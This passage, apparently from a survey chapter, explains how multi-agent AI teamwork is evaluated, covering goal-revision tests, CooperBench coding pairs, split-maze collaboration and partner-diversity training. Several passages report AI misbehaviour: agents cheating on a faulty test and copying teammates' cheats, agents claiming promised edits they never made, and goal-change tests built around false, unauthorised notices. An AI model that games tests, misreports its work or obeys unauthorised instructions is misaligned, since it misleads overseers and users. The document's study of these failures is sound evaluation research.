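If every new message in a test is genuine, an agent can get a perfect score by obeying whatever it read last. A useful test therefore also includes instructions that the agent should refuse. Kim and colleagues' scripted teams show why it needs both kinds. These are their completions by the short deadline:

| Scripted team | Genuine change of goal | False notice |
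|---|---|---|
| Adopts verified notices only | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Acknowledges notices but never adopts them | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Adopts every notice | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

A test of goal revision needs both genuine and false notices. A team that adopts every notice does as well as a careful team when all the notices are genuine, and so does a team that never changes its goal when they are all false. A simple combined measure is the share of genuine notices an agent adopts minus the share of false notices it adopts. Agents that adopt everything or nothing score 0, and an agent that adopts only genuine notices scores 1. The small language model adopted neither the genuine nor the false notice in full episodes, so its failure to adopt the false one is not evidence of caution.

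A change of goal also shouldn't cancel every earlier rule. An agent that switches from repairs to deliveries may still have to avoid a protected road. To test this, the designer has to ensure that an earlier duty is still unfinished when the goal changes. In most of the disturbances, each agent's retained duty takes one unit of work, which the agent might finish before the change. Kim and colleagues raised this to four units in the retained-constraint cases.

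The tester should record attempted violations as well as successful ones. One scripted team tried forbidden shortcuts 1,533 times, and the simulator blocked every attempt. Counting only successful violations would have given that team a zero, the same as a team that never tried.

Strategic World makes false notices fairly easy to recognise, because it labels each notice as verified or unverified and as authorised or unauthorised. Genuine notices are always both verified and authorised, and false ones are neither, so an agent can pass by checking only one label. A harder test would include a message from a real teammate who has no authority to change the goal. The agent would then have to check the sender's authority as well as their identity.

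### When agents choose their own goals

An autotelic agent sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. This lets it practise many skills without a designer listing them, but makes cooperation harder to learn. For example, two robots will rarely learn to carry a table together if each decides separately what to practise.

In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) studied this with two agents in a room with six landmarks. There are 6 individual goals, each met when either agent reaches a particular landmark, and 15 cooperative goals, each met when the agents reach both landmarks in a particular pair. If each agent picks one of the 21 goals at random, the chance that both pick the same cooperative goal is 15 × (1/21)², or about 3.4%.

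The researchers varied goal alignment, the share of training episodes in which both agents pursue the same cooperative goal, by changing how often they assigned the agents a common goal. In tests where both agents had the same goal, agents that had always chosen separately in training earned an average reward of 0.828. Agents assigned a common goal in half of the training episodes earned 0.913, almost as much as the 0.917 earned by those that always had one.

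Choosing goals separately could have hurt performance because agents didn't know why they had failed, or because too many pairs of goals were impossible to achieve together, which left too few useful episodes to practise in. To find out which, Nisioti and colleagues showed each agent both goals. The agents learned to recognise impossible combinations but did about as well as before, so the main problem was probably the lack of useful episodes.

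The researchers also let agents align their goals by themselves. Before each episode, a randomly chosen leader picks a goal and sends one of 30 messages, which have no meaning at first. The follower then picks its own goal. Each agent keeps a table of the average reward it has earned with each combination of goal and message, and uses it to choose and interpret messages. Pairs trained this way earned 0.914, almost the same as pairs that always received a common goal.

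This is good evidence that agents can learn to align their goals without a central controller. But in the final test the tester chooses the goal for both agents, so it measures the skills they learned, not their ability to agree. The pairs had also trained together, and those with more alignment relied more on fixed roles, such as one agent always going to the same one of two landmarks. The messages and roles are both conventions that a stranger may not share, so only cross-play in which the agents choose their own goals would show whether they can align goals with strangers.

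Agents can sometimes cooperate without choosing identical goals. Some followers learned to choose a cooperative goal that included the leader's individual goal. Similarly, if one housemate says they are buying pasta, the other can buy the sauce and count on a full dinner. The follower earns the larger reward for a cooperative goal and the leader loses nothing, but the alignment measure counts this as a failure. A better measure would also record whether both goals can be achieved together.

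### When social ties change what is worth doing

Agents may also need new goals when their relationships change. *AdaSociety* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an environment in which agents gather materials and make tools, and new tools reveal new resources and tasks. For example, an agent can see coal only if it has a hammer. Agents can also form and break ties that determine who shares rewards or information. BIGAI, the institute that led the work, still lists the environment among its benchmarks on its *Specialized Testing* page.

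In the simpler tasks, carpenters can make hammers but can hold only one each. Miners can't make them, but they can store many and earn more for each. A carpenter who shares rewards with a miner should therefore make hammers and leave them for the miner. If they stop sharing rewards, giving hammers away no longer benefits the carpenter, even though nobody has given it a new instruction.

AdaSociety has three small games built around such ties. In Social Structure, the environment imposes the ties and can change them during an episode, for instance at steps 30 and 60. In Contract, agents first choose groups and then divide each group's rewards equally. In Negotiation, they also bargain over the shares. The table gives average rewards as a percentage of a reference score, which the researchers call the oracle:

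| Game | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training in stages | GPT-4 with scripted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, easy | 23% | 91% | 84% |
| Contract, hard | 12% | 28% | 65% |
| Negotiation, easy | 23% | 35% | 87% |
| Negotiation, hard | 11% | 19% | 69% |

Agents trained in stages started with shared rewards, then had their ties varied at random, and finally chose their own ties. Their large advantage in the easy Contract game suggests that agents need to learn what cooperation is worth before they can choose partners well. GPT-4's scores can't be fairly compared with the others, because the researchers told it the rules and what each kind of agent could do, and used hand-written code to control its movements.

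None of these averages directly measures goal revision. In one Social Structure test, rewards fell after the ties changed and approached the level agents earned under the final arrangement alone. The agents may have adapted well to ties that yielded lower rewards, or they may have kept old habits that didn't suit the new ties. To tell which happened, a tester could save the game when the ties change and let an agent trained only for the new ties continue from there. The difference between its reward and the original agent's would estimate how much reward the original agent lost by failing to adapt.

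## Testing teamwork on long tasks

Agents that agree on a goal can still fail to reach it. On a long task, such as adding features to a program, they also have to divide the work, tell each other what they find and combine the results. When a team fails, the tester needs to know whether its members lacked the skills for the task or worked together badly.

### What to compare the team with

The tester can separate these causes with control runs like those used to check a task's design, each with a suitable budget:

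| Arrangement | What it measures | Equal budget |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all the work | Whether splitting the work helps | As much as the whole team gets |
| Each member does its own part alone | Whether the members have the skill | As much as that member gets in the team |
| The team, or one agent, gets everyone's information | Whether poor communication is the obstacle | As much as the team gets, with no charge for messages |

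Suppose two agents each write half of a program, and each succeeds alone 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, both halves will be right in 64% of attempts. A team that succeeds only 40% of the time has lost 36 percentage points to lack of skill and 24 to working together. If the same team succeeds 60% of the time when each agent has all the information, poor communication explains most of those 24 points.

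A team and a single agent can have equal budgets by one measure and very unequal budgets by another. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a single agent and a team of eight the same number of scheduling steps on ten software projects. The team completed 16.0% of the groups of requirements and the single agent 8.2%. But the team used 45.2 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per run, against 3.4 million for the single agent. With 13 times as many tokens, the single agent might have caught up or might have got stuck, and only a run with that budget would show which. Reports should also list elapsed time separately, because a team that finishes sooner can be worth the extra tokens.

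### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) compared pairs of coding agents with single agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature's description and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. Each can take up to 100 actions.

The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for every set of features and checking that it passed all the tests. But in 77.3% of tasks, their separate solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, to keep programming from being the main difficulty.

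The agents may divide the work however they like. When they finish, the evaluation merges their changes. If a standard merge fails, it tries keeping both agents' edits, and then uses a small language model to repair trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The agents never see the tests, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes those for both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents | Retention |
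|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 0.68 |

Khatua and colleagues round the success rate of the two leading models' pairs to 25%. Retention is the pairs' success rate divided by the single agent's, with each averaged over ten difficulty bands. The weakest model has the highest retention, probably because its single-agent success rate was already so low, so retention is only useful alongside the raw scores.

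Each pair had 200 actions in total, twice as many as the single agent. Raising the limit did not improve the results, so a shortage of actions does not explain the gap.

A revised version of the paper, which Khatua and colleagues presented in October 2026, adds a comparison between each pair's results and its members' results when working alone. Pairs of the best models failed about half the time, even on tasks where each agent could solve its own feature alone. Some of those failures may be due to chance. If each agent solved its feature in 80% of attempts, the pair would fail 36% of repeat attempts even with perfect teamwork. However, pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, so splitting the work does not make the tasks impossible.

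### Why the pairs failed

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but these did not raise their final success rate. With only a standard merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4% of tasks when they could talk and 13.9% when they could not. After the evaluation also tried its two ways of repairing merge conflicts, the pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could talk. The agents had used messages mainly to avoid editing the same lines, and the repairs could often fix conflicts from such edits anyway.

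Khatua and colleagues describe a typical failure in Jinja, a library for filling in templates. One agent was adding an option to distinguish capital from lowercase letters when grouping items, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, and agreed in detail on who would edit which lines. But the first agent set the capital-letters option to off by default, while the second reported that the default was on. Neither noticed, because they had discussed where to make changes but not what the changes should do.

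The researchers read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done with a tick, but the merged program did not contain it.
- In 26%, communication broke down. For example, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

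The partner could not inspect the promised check, because it was in a separate copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest having agents paste the relevant lines into their messages so that partners can verify a claim. Early planning also seems to help. Agents whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for the others, though agents that plan early may also be better in other ways.

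### Results with later models

A single model is no longer better than every kind of team, although Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quoted Zhu in April 2026 as saying that "a single model is better than two agents sharing the work." In May, a project report from CooperBench (2026) gave results for GPT-5.5. Du and colleagues later recalculated them after removing 183 tasks they judged unfair, such as one that specifies two file formats but tests a third.

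| Arrangement | Success, all tasks | Success, 469 remaining tasks | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 66% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal partners | 51% | 59% | 3 min 26 s |
| A leader and a member | 62% | 74% | 4 min 6 s |

For equal partners, the gap had shrunk to about five points. The newer model may not be the only reason, because these partners could also fetch each other's code. Fetching code created a new problem. In 32% of tasks, both agents ended up with identical changes, which often meant that one of the features had been lost.

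The leader's advantage came from combining both features and rerunning the tests, which took about two more minutes after the member had finished. In a smaller test, success fell from 31 of 50 tasks to 15 of 46 when the researchers removed the team's shared notes. The report has no token counts, so it can't show that the team would outperform a single agent using the same number of tokens.

Du and colleagues also tested their own system, Relic, which turns recurring problems into rules that the software enforces, such as requiring a review before a merge. Two agents using Claude Opus 4.6 under Relic solved 79% of the 469 remaining tasks, more than the GPT-5.5 team with a leader. The choice of tasks affects this comparison, because Relic had solved only 21 of the 183 removed tasks, while the team with a leader had solved 54. Over all 652 tasks, counting missing verdicts as failures, Relic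 solved 60% and the team with a leader 62%.

In a comparison on 47 tasks, all run with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26, an unstructured pair solved 13, and a pair using Relic solved 28. Relic's two-task lead is too small to show that it beats a single agent, but the drop to 13 shows that unstructured pairs still had serious trouble with this model. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026.

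### A maze split between two agents

In CooperBench, an agent can fail because of programming, communication or merging. *The Collaboration Gap* uses a simpler task, in which two agents must find a route through a maze of 36 squares. Each agent gets a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents talk for up to 50 turns and must agree on each move. Another model then reads the conversation and extracts the route.

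The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the shortest distance from start to goal and b is the remaining distance from the last valid position. If the goal is eight steps from the start and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75.

The study tested 32 models in three arrangements. With the whole map, about half the models solved nearly every maze alone. With both half-maps, which is equivalent to perfect communication, about a third did clearly worse than with the whole map. When two copies of a model each held one half-map, nearly all the models did worse than they did alone. Most models could therefore combine the information but could not exchange it well. However, only pairs had to agree on each move, so that requirement may explain part of the gap.

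Some pairs failed because they never agreed on the order of coordinates. One agent wrote the row first and the other read the column first, so (1,2) meant a different square to each. Since the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, the agents had no early sign of the mistake.

Mixed pairs usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, but they sometimes scored lower than the weaker model did with a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, for example, each did better with a copy of themselves than with each other. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 set up a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares when it started, but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it spoke second. This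 is another reason to rotate candidates through the seats.

Pairs of weaker models also did much better when o3 wrote just the opening message and they continued without it. The longer the weaker models had already talked before o3 was brought in, the less it helped.

### When each member holds part of the evidence

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) ask in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* what agents should tell each other when each has only part of the evidence for a joint decision. In their mathematical example, Alice and Bob have to approve or reject a plan. Alice's first clue makes approval 70% likely to be right. Bob's clue lowers this to 55%. Alice has a second clue that would lower it to 45%, but she can't interpret it until she knows Bob's.

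If they exchange only recommendations, both say "approve". Bob would have said the same if his clue had been favourable, so Alice learns nothing from him, and they approve the plan although the evidence as a whole is against it. If they exchange probabilities, Alice can work out Bob's clue from his 55%. She can then use her second clue, and they reject the plan. Across all the possible clues in this example, they make the wrong choice a quarter of the time if they exchange only recommendations.

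This works only if the stated probabilities are accurate. When Shi and colleagues had language models exchange either moves or probabilities in the split maze, exchanging raw probabilities usually worked no better than exchanging moves. After the researchers corrected the probabilities using 100 practice mazes, average success at least doubled. But the correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4 nano, a simple rule that discouraged moving up or left worked about as well as the correction. Much of that model's improvement therefore came from knowing which directions were usually correct, rather than from combining evidence better.

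The study also found that the collaboration gap persists in GPT-5.4 nano, a newer small model. It solved more than 85% of the mazes with the whole map, but almost none when two copies sent each other their full responses. The GPT-4.1 groups described earlier improved greatly when every agent shared all its facts, but each agent had only a piece of evidence to pass on, not a long response.

### Measuring how a team works

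A final score shows that a team failed, but the record of its work can show where. Three useful measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant work | Share of the work that two agents both did | It counts deliberate double-checking as waste |
| Unanswered messages | Share of direct questions with no useful reply before the asker had to act | Some questions do not need an answer |
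| Kept promises | Share of checkable promises that the final result fulfils | An agent that promises almost nothing can score 100% |

Work that became useless when the objective changed belongs in a separate category, because the agent may have been the only one doing it.

People or language models have to identify the questions and promises. Khatua and colleagues required their model to quote at least two passages as evidence before it could report a communication error. Human experts agreed with the model's labels for a broader list of symptoms in 48 of 50 cases.

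A team's activity is a poor measure of what it delivers. In one of the software projects that Du and colleagues studied, the ordinary team of eight accepted 168 changes but merged only two bundles of changes into the shared program. The team under Relic accepted 118 changes and merged 76 bundles.

Logging what agents read and write can also show where coordination fails. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra coordinated through a shared store of notes in all 50 valid runs, while GPT-5.4 mini did so in 26 of 49. In the main study, models differed mostly in whether they wrote to the store, and less in whether they used what they read there.

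One process score cannot replace the others. *CoCoBench* (2026) scored four coordination abilities in 897 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, found correlations between them of only −0.10 to 0.16, and concluded that the abilities are distinct. Noisy scoring would also produce low correlations, so a tester should first check that two judges give the same run similar scores.

### When members want different things

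Agents with separate rewards, however skilled, may not cooperate because doing so does not increase their own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, and recent language models consistently defect when they play the game only once.

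CoopEval keeps the games and the six models the same and changes the rules around them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports the average results over four such games, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 |
| Reputation, long histories | New partners each round, with records of their past and of their former partners' past | 0.23 |
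| Reputation, short histories | New partners each round, with records of their own recent games | 0.32 |
| Repetition | Many rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | A third party that can choose for the players, following a public plan | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Payments between players that depend on what they do | 0.80 |

A contract might require anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player would then get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other did. The same selfish agent would now cooperate, so cooperation measured under only one set of rules reflects the rules as much as the agent.

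Tewolde also simulated what happens if the models that earn more become more common. The average fell to 0.02 without a mechanism and rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. The ranking of mechanisms is provisional because the study tried only one or two versions of each. Contracts and mediation may have done well partly because of how players proposed and voted on them.

The Concordia contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, set its dilemmas in the text-based worlds described earlier instead of in payoff tables. These worlds are closer to real negotiations, but they make failures harder to interpret. An agent that rejects a deal may have misread the story, distrusted its partner or correctly judged that the deal was bad. Testing the same agent on a version with the payoffs written out would help distinguish a misreading from a deliberate choice.

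### When fitting in is bad teamwork

Cooperation can also harm people outside the team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty visible test that every correct program failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

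When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating was less common when the cheats were labelled as rejected, but it didn't stop. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but they may also have cheated because the record showed them code that worked.

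Warnings from an honest teammate helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already labelled it as accepted.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always last. Most experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and all involved programming with a faulty test, so the rates may be very different with other models or tasks.

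These agents read their teammates' work, adopted the group's convention and raised the group's score on the visible tests, which is much of what a teamwork test usually rewards. A cheater could earn a positive VORP on those tests. A tester can avoid rewarding cheating by scoring the work with hidden tests, adding a teammate that breaks a rule, and recording whether the focal agent copies the violation, ignores it or reports it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but it would have scored zero on a benchmark that counted only passed visible tests.

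## Training agents with many partners and testing transfer

Researchers also train agents in multi-policy environments, hoping that practice with many partners will prepare the agents for new ones. The researchers then have to test for transfer by checking whether the agents still do well with partners and layouts that weren't in their training.

### The training loop

Most methods repeat some version of these steps:

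1. Sample a partner from the training pool and a layout from the training layouts, without telling the agent which partner it has.
2. Play one or more episodes, recording what the agent observes, does and earns.
3. Update the focal policy and leave the partner's unchanged. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes an action more likely if it earned more than expected, and limits how far the policy can change in one update.
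4. Refresh the pool, for example by adding a partner that the agent does badly with. ROTATE does this, while Fictitious Co-Play keeps its pool fixed.
5. At regular intervals, measure the agent's score with separate tuning partners, and stop when that score no longer improves.

Suppose the agent's score with its training partners rises from 150 to 180 to 190 over three checks, while its score with the tuning partners goes from 120 to 140 to 125. The researcher should keep the version from the second check, because the last gain probably came from adapting to habits peculiar to the training partners.

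The loop looks for the policy π that maximises

E₍ₘ,ₚ₎ [ J(π, p; m) ]

which is the expected return with partner p in layout m, averaged over the partners and layouts in training. Most research on unfamiliar partners fixes m and varies p. A researcher can also vary m and let the agent play with a copy of itself, or vary both.

### Remembering a partner or modelling it

To adapt to an unfamiliar partner, an agent needs some record of what that partner has done. The simplest way to provide one is to train a recurrent network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The network has a memory, but only the game's reward determines what it learns to store there.

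LIAM and MeLIBA give the network the additional task of modeling its partner. LIAM compresses the agent's own history into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct from them what the partner saw and did. MeLIBA learns to infer what kind of partner the agent has, and updates this belief during play. Both methods give the policy the resulting description of the partner as an input.

*JaxAHT* compared these methods with recurrent PPO on five tasks. After the tuning described earlier, the researchers trained each method with five random seeds. Methods in the same class got the same number of training steps. For example, these three each got 30 million on the easier tasks.

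PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA scored about the same in two sizes of the foraging game. In a small version of Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO. But MeLIBA was clearly the best in the two Overcooked kitchens, and LIAM also beat PPO in one of them.

The researchers attribute this to roles. A cook whose partner handles only onions has to handle the plates, and a cook whose partner handles only plates has to handle the onions, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. In the other games, the recurrent network may already learn what it needs about its partner, and the extra task may interfere with learning to score. This explanation is plausible, but Hanabi and Overcooked differ in many other ways. A direct test would compare the methods in two versions of the same kitchen, only one of which requires separate roles.

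*JaxAHT* also compared ways of producing training partners, and no method was best on every task. ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play's strong result is surprising because researchers designed several of its competitors to fix its weaknesses. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computation less carefully.

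Adding more partners of the same kind has limited value. *PopGen* (2026) reports that more varied training pools raised the average reward with held-out partners, but the gains levelled off beyond four partners. In two of its tasks, agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play scored zero with their worst partner, which an average can hide. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that Fictitious Co-Play agents performed worse when the test partners were produced by a different procedure from the training partners. Performance did not drop for agents trained with partners that had humanlike limits on perception and movement.

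### Learning from the record of play

A model can also learn during a test, without any change to its weights, by reading the record of its recent episodes. In algorithm distillation, researchers record an agent's learning with one partner, from random play to skilled play, and train a model to predict each next action in many such records. They hope the model will learn how to improve, and will do so with a new partner. A related method, the decision-pretrained transformer, learns to predict the best action from a record of play.

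Jing and colleagues, whose negative results appeared earlier, trained both methods on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners. All the training partners had learned by reinforcement learning, and all the test partners followed hand-written rules. The study also included AMAGO, which learns from the same records but is trained to maximise reward. These are the average returns:

| Test | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained transformer | AMAGO | Random play |
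|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar layouts | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new layouts | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The averages are a weak measure of teamwork, because some partners needed no help and others could hardly be helped. In four of the six familiar layouts, the most self-sufficient partners earned 40 points with either of the first two methods, and between 35 and 40 with a teammate that moved at random. The two least capable kinds of partner earned nothing with either method in those layouts. The two wide layouts were more informative, as both methods did worse than random play in one and better in the other.

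Stronger evidence against the methods is that they did not improve from episode to episode, even with longer records, larger models and information about the partner's actions.

The lower scores in new layouts do not show that layouts matter more than partners, because the second test changed both and used different kitchens from the first. To separate the two effects, a tester needs all four combinations of familiar and new partners with familiar and new layouts.

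### Varying the world instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents with copies of themselves in a huge number of layouts. In their simplest game, there are two green squares, and two agents score only when each stands on a different square. Agents trained in only one layout settled on a convention, such as "I go up and you go down", and failed with partners from other runs. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play coped with new partners but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained by self-play in random layouts coped with both changes. With new partners in a layout they had never seen, they scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for perfect play.

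The researchers then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens. They trained agents with each method for 3 billion steps and tested them with partners from other training runs. Agents trained across many generated kitchens scored higher on average in the five original kitchens than agents trained in those kitchens, including ones trained with a varied pool of partners. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero.

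Training in many kitchens may help an agent work with new partners because it can't rely on a memorised route and has to learn rules that work anywhere. One such rule seems to be to keep out of the partner's way, since agents trained this way collided least with human partners. Varied layouts also put the agent in more kinds of situation, and *OvercookedV2* showed that unfamiliar situations cause much of the failure with new partners in the original game.

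The test kitchens were only partly new to the agents. The generator takes its walls from the five original kitchens and moves the pots, onions, plates and counters around. It excluded the original kitchens themselves, but the agents had practised within the same walls, so the result shows transfer only within a family of similar kitchens.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* presents CECP, which varies both partners and layouts. CECP first trains several agents by self-play across many layouts and keeps early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trains with all of these versions across many layouts. The new agent must also predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do.

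The study tested all four combinations of familiar and new partners and goals in a game where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Every method did well when both were familiar. Agents trained in one layout failed when the goals moved, whether or not they had trained with varied partners. Agents trained by self-play across layouts handled new goals well but did worse with new partners, and when both were new, they scored about half as much as CECP agents. CECP agents also scored highest in Overcooked, both in the original kitchens and in 100 new ones.

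This is good evidence that varied layouts do not always prevent agents from forming private conventions. But CECP adds both varied partners and the prediction task, and its cross-play scores fell when the researchers removed the prediction task, so partners can't explain all of the improvement over self-play across layouts. When the researchers compared how differently training partners acted in the same situations, CECP's were also no more varied than Fictitious Co-Play's and less varied than CoMeDi's. In Overcooked, varied layouts probably explain most of CECP's lead over methods trained in a single kitchen.

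When Jha and colleagues specialised their agents by training them for another 100 million steps in one kitchen, the agents got better at working with new partners there but worse in other kitchens.

### Finding out what a partner can do

An agent that trains only with inflexible partners learns to follow. It accepts whatever convention its partner begins with, even if the partner could switch to a better one. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, address this by adding partners with limited flexibility:

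1. Train a population by self-play, so that each member settles on one convention.
2. Pair all the members, and group those that score similarly with the same teammates. Each group stands for one convention.
3. Train a set of adaptable partners. Each practises with only some of the groups, so it can follow only some of the conventions.
4. Train the final agent with both the inflexible and the adaptable partners.

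The final agent has to discover which conventions its partner can follow and choose the best of them. The researchers tested this in three games. In the first, two players try to choose the same action for 20 rounds. In the second, they try to meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third they build an object by using tools in a suitable order. The table gives normalised scores for the versions in which every convention has a different value:

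| Game | Inflexible partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Inflexible partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the building game, most other agents got stuck with adaptable partners because the agent and its partner each waited for the other to commit. ConventionPlay's agents learned to try a better convention first, which wastes time if the partner can't change. With an inflexible partner in the matching game, ConventionPlay's agents tried other actions for three to six rounds, while most other agents gave in within three.

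Sriraman and colleagues summarise the results as a gain of 10–50% with adaptable partners and a loss of at most 5% with inflexible ones. In one version of the building game, however, where only some conventions had different values, the loss was about 7 points. The gains also appeared with hand-written adaptable partners that the agents had not met in training, and the layouts did not cause them. A pool of only inflexible partners therefore leaves out an important ability, however many conventions it covers.

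### Cooperation that comes from uncertainty

Varied partners can also change whether self-interested agents cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learner and half against a simple player defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of player they faced.

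Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect if they met only other learners, or if the researchers told them who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps:

- Agents that meet many unknown players learn to work out how a player behaves and adjust to it within an episode.
- This makes them open to extortion. A player can reward them just enough to keep them cooperating while it takes the larger share.
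- When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating.

The researchers trained agents on each step separately and observed each effect. But the evidence comes from one small game, and the agents cooperate because of pressure, not out of concern for their partner. The same training taught them to exploit an adaptable player that did not push back. A test of such agents should therefore include a partner they can exploit without pushback.

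This result shows that partner variety can matter even when the agent's usual partner is another copy of the same kind of learner. It doesn't test the value of varied worlds, because there was no layout to vary. Together with the other studies, the result suggests that training should vary whatever will be unfamiliar in use. For example, a robot mainly needs varied homes in training if it will work with one person in many homes, and varied partners if it will work in one warehouse with a changing staff.

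### One trained agent among four others

A language model can change its partners' behaviour by arguing with them. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues studied this in *You Only Align Once* (2026), using the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team's members speak in turn and then vote to cooperate (black) or defect (red). If both teams cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count 3, 5 and 10 times as much as the others.

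The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and argue for cooperation. They kept the examples with principled arguments and used them to train Qwen3-14B, a small model. They then placed one trained agent in a team with four untrained copies of Qwen3-14B, and used stories that had not appeared in training, such as a trade war:

| Fifth member of the team | Rounds in which the team cooperated |
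|---|---|
| Another untrained agent | 24.8% |
| Agent trained on general reasoning | 41% |
| Trained agent that may only state its vote | 38% |
| Trained agent that may argue | 62.2% |

Cooperation rose from 24.8% to 62.2%, but only about 24 of those 37 percentage points depended on letting the agent argue. An agent trained on unrelated reasoning problems also raised cooperation, and so did a trained agent that gave no reasons.

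The share of cooperative rounds is also an incomplete measure of success. The researchers kept examples of cooperation regardless of what the other team did, and removed those that argued for retaliation. Against a team that always defects, a team that always cooperates would lose 150 points, while one that always defects would lose 75. The method can also spread defection. An agent trained to argue for it reduced cooperation among LLaMA agents from 62% to 13%.

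Hsing and colleagues next used the model in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and have to trade in pairs. They told all the agents to exploit others, but a population of only trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for an untrained population. The model's own cooperative behaviour therefore carried over to a very different environment.

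The trained agents' influence on others carried over much less. When the researchers mixed trained agents into a neutral population, trades between two untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained agents present, 34.5% when trained agents made up a fifth of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half. In the Red-Black Game, all four teammates hear every argument, while in Sugarscape an agent can persuade only one partner at a time. Tests of transfer to a new world therefore need to measure the trained agent's behavior and its partners' behavior separately.

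### When a training environment stops being a fair test

A test uses a few situations to estimate an ability that should carry over to many others. An agent trained to succeed in those situations can raise its score by learning whatever they happen to have in common.

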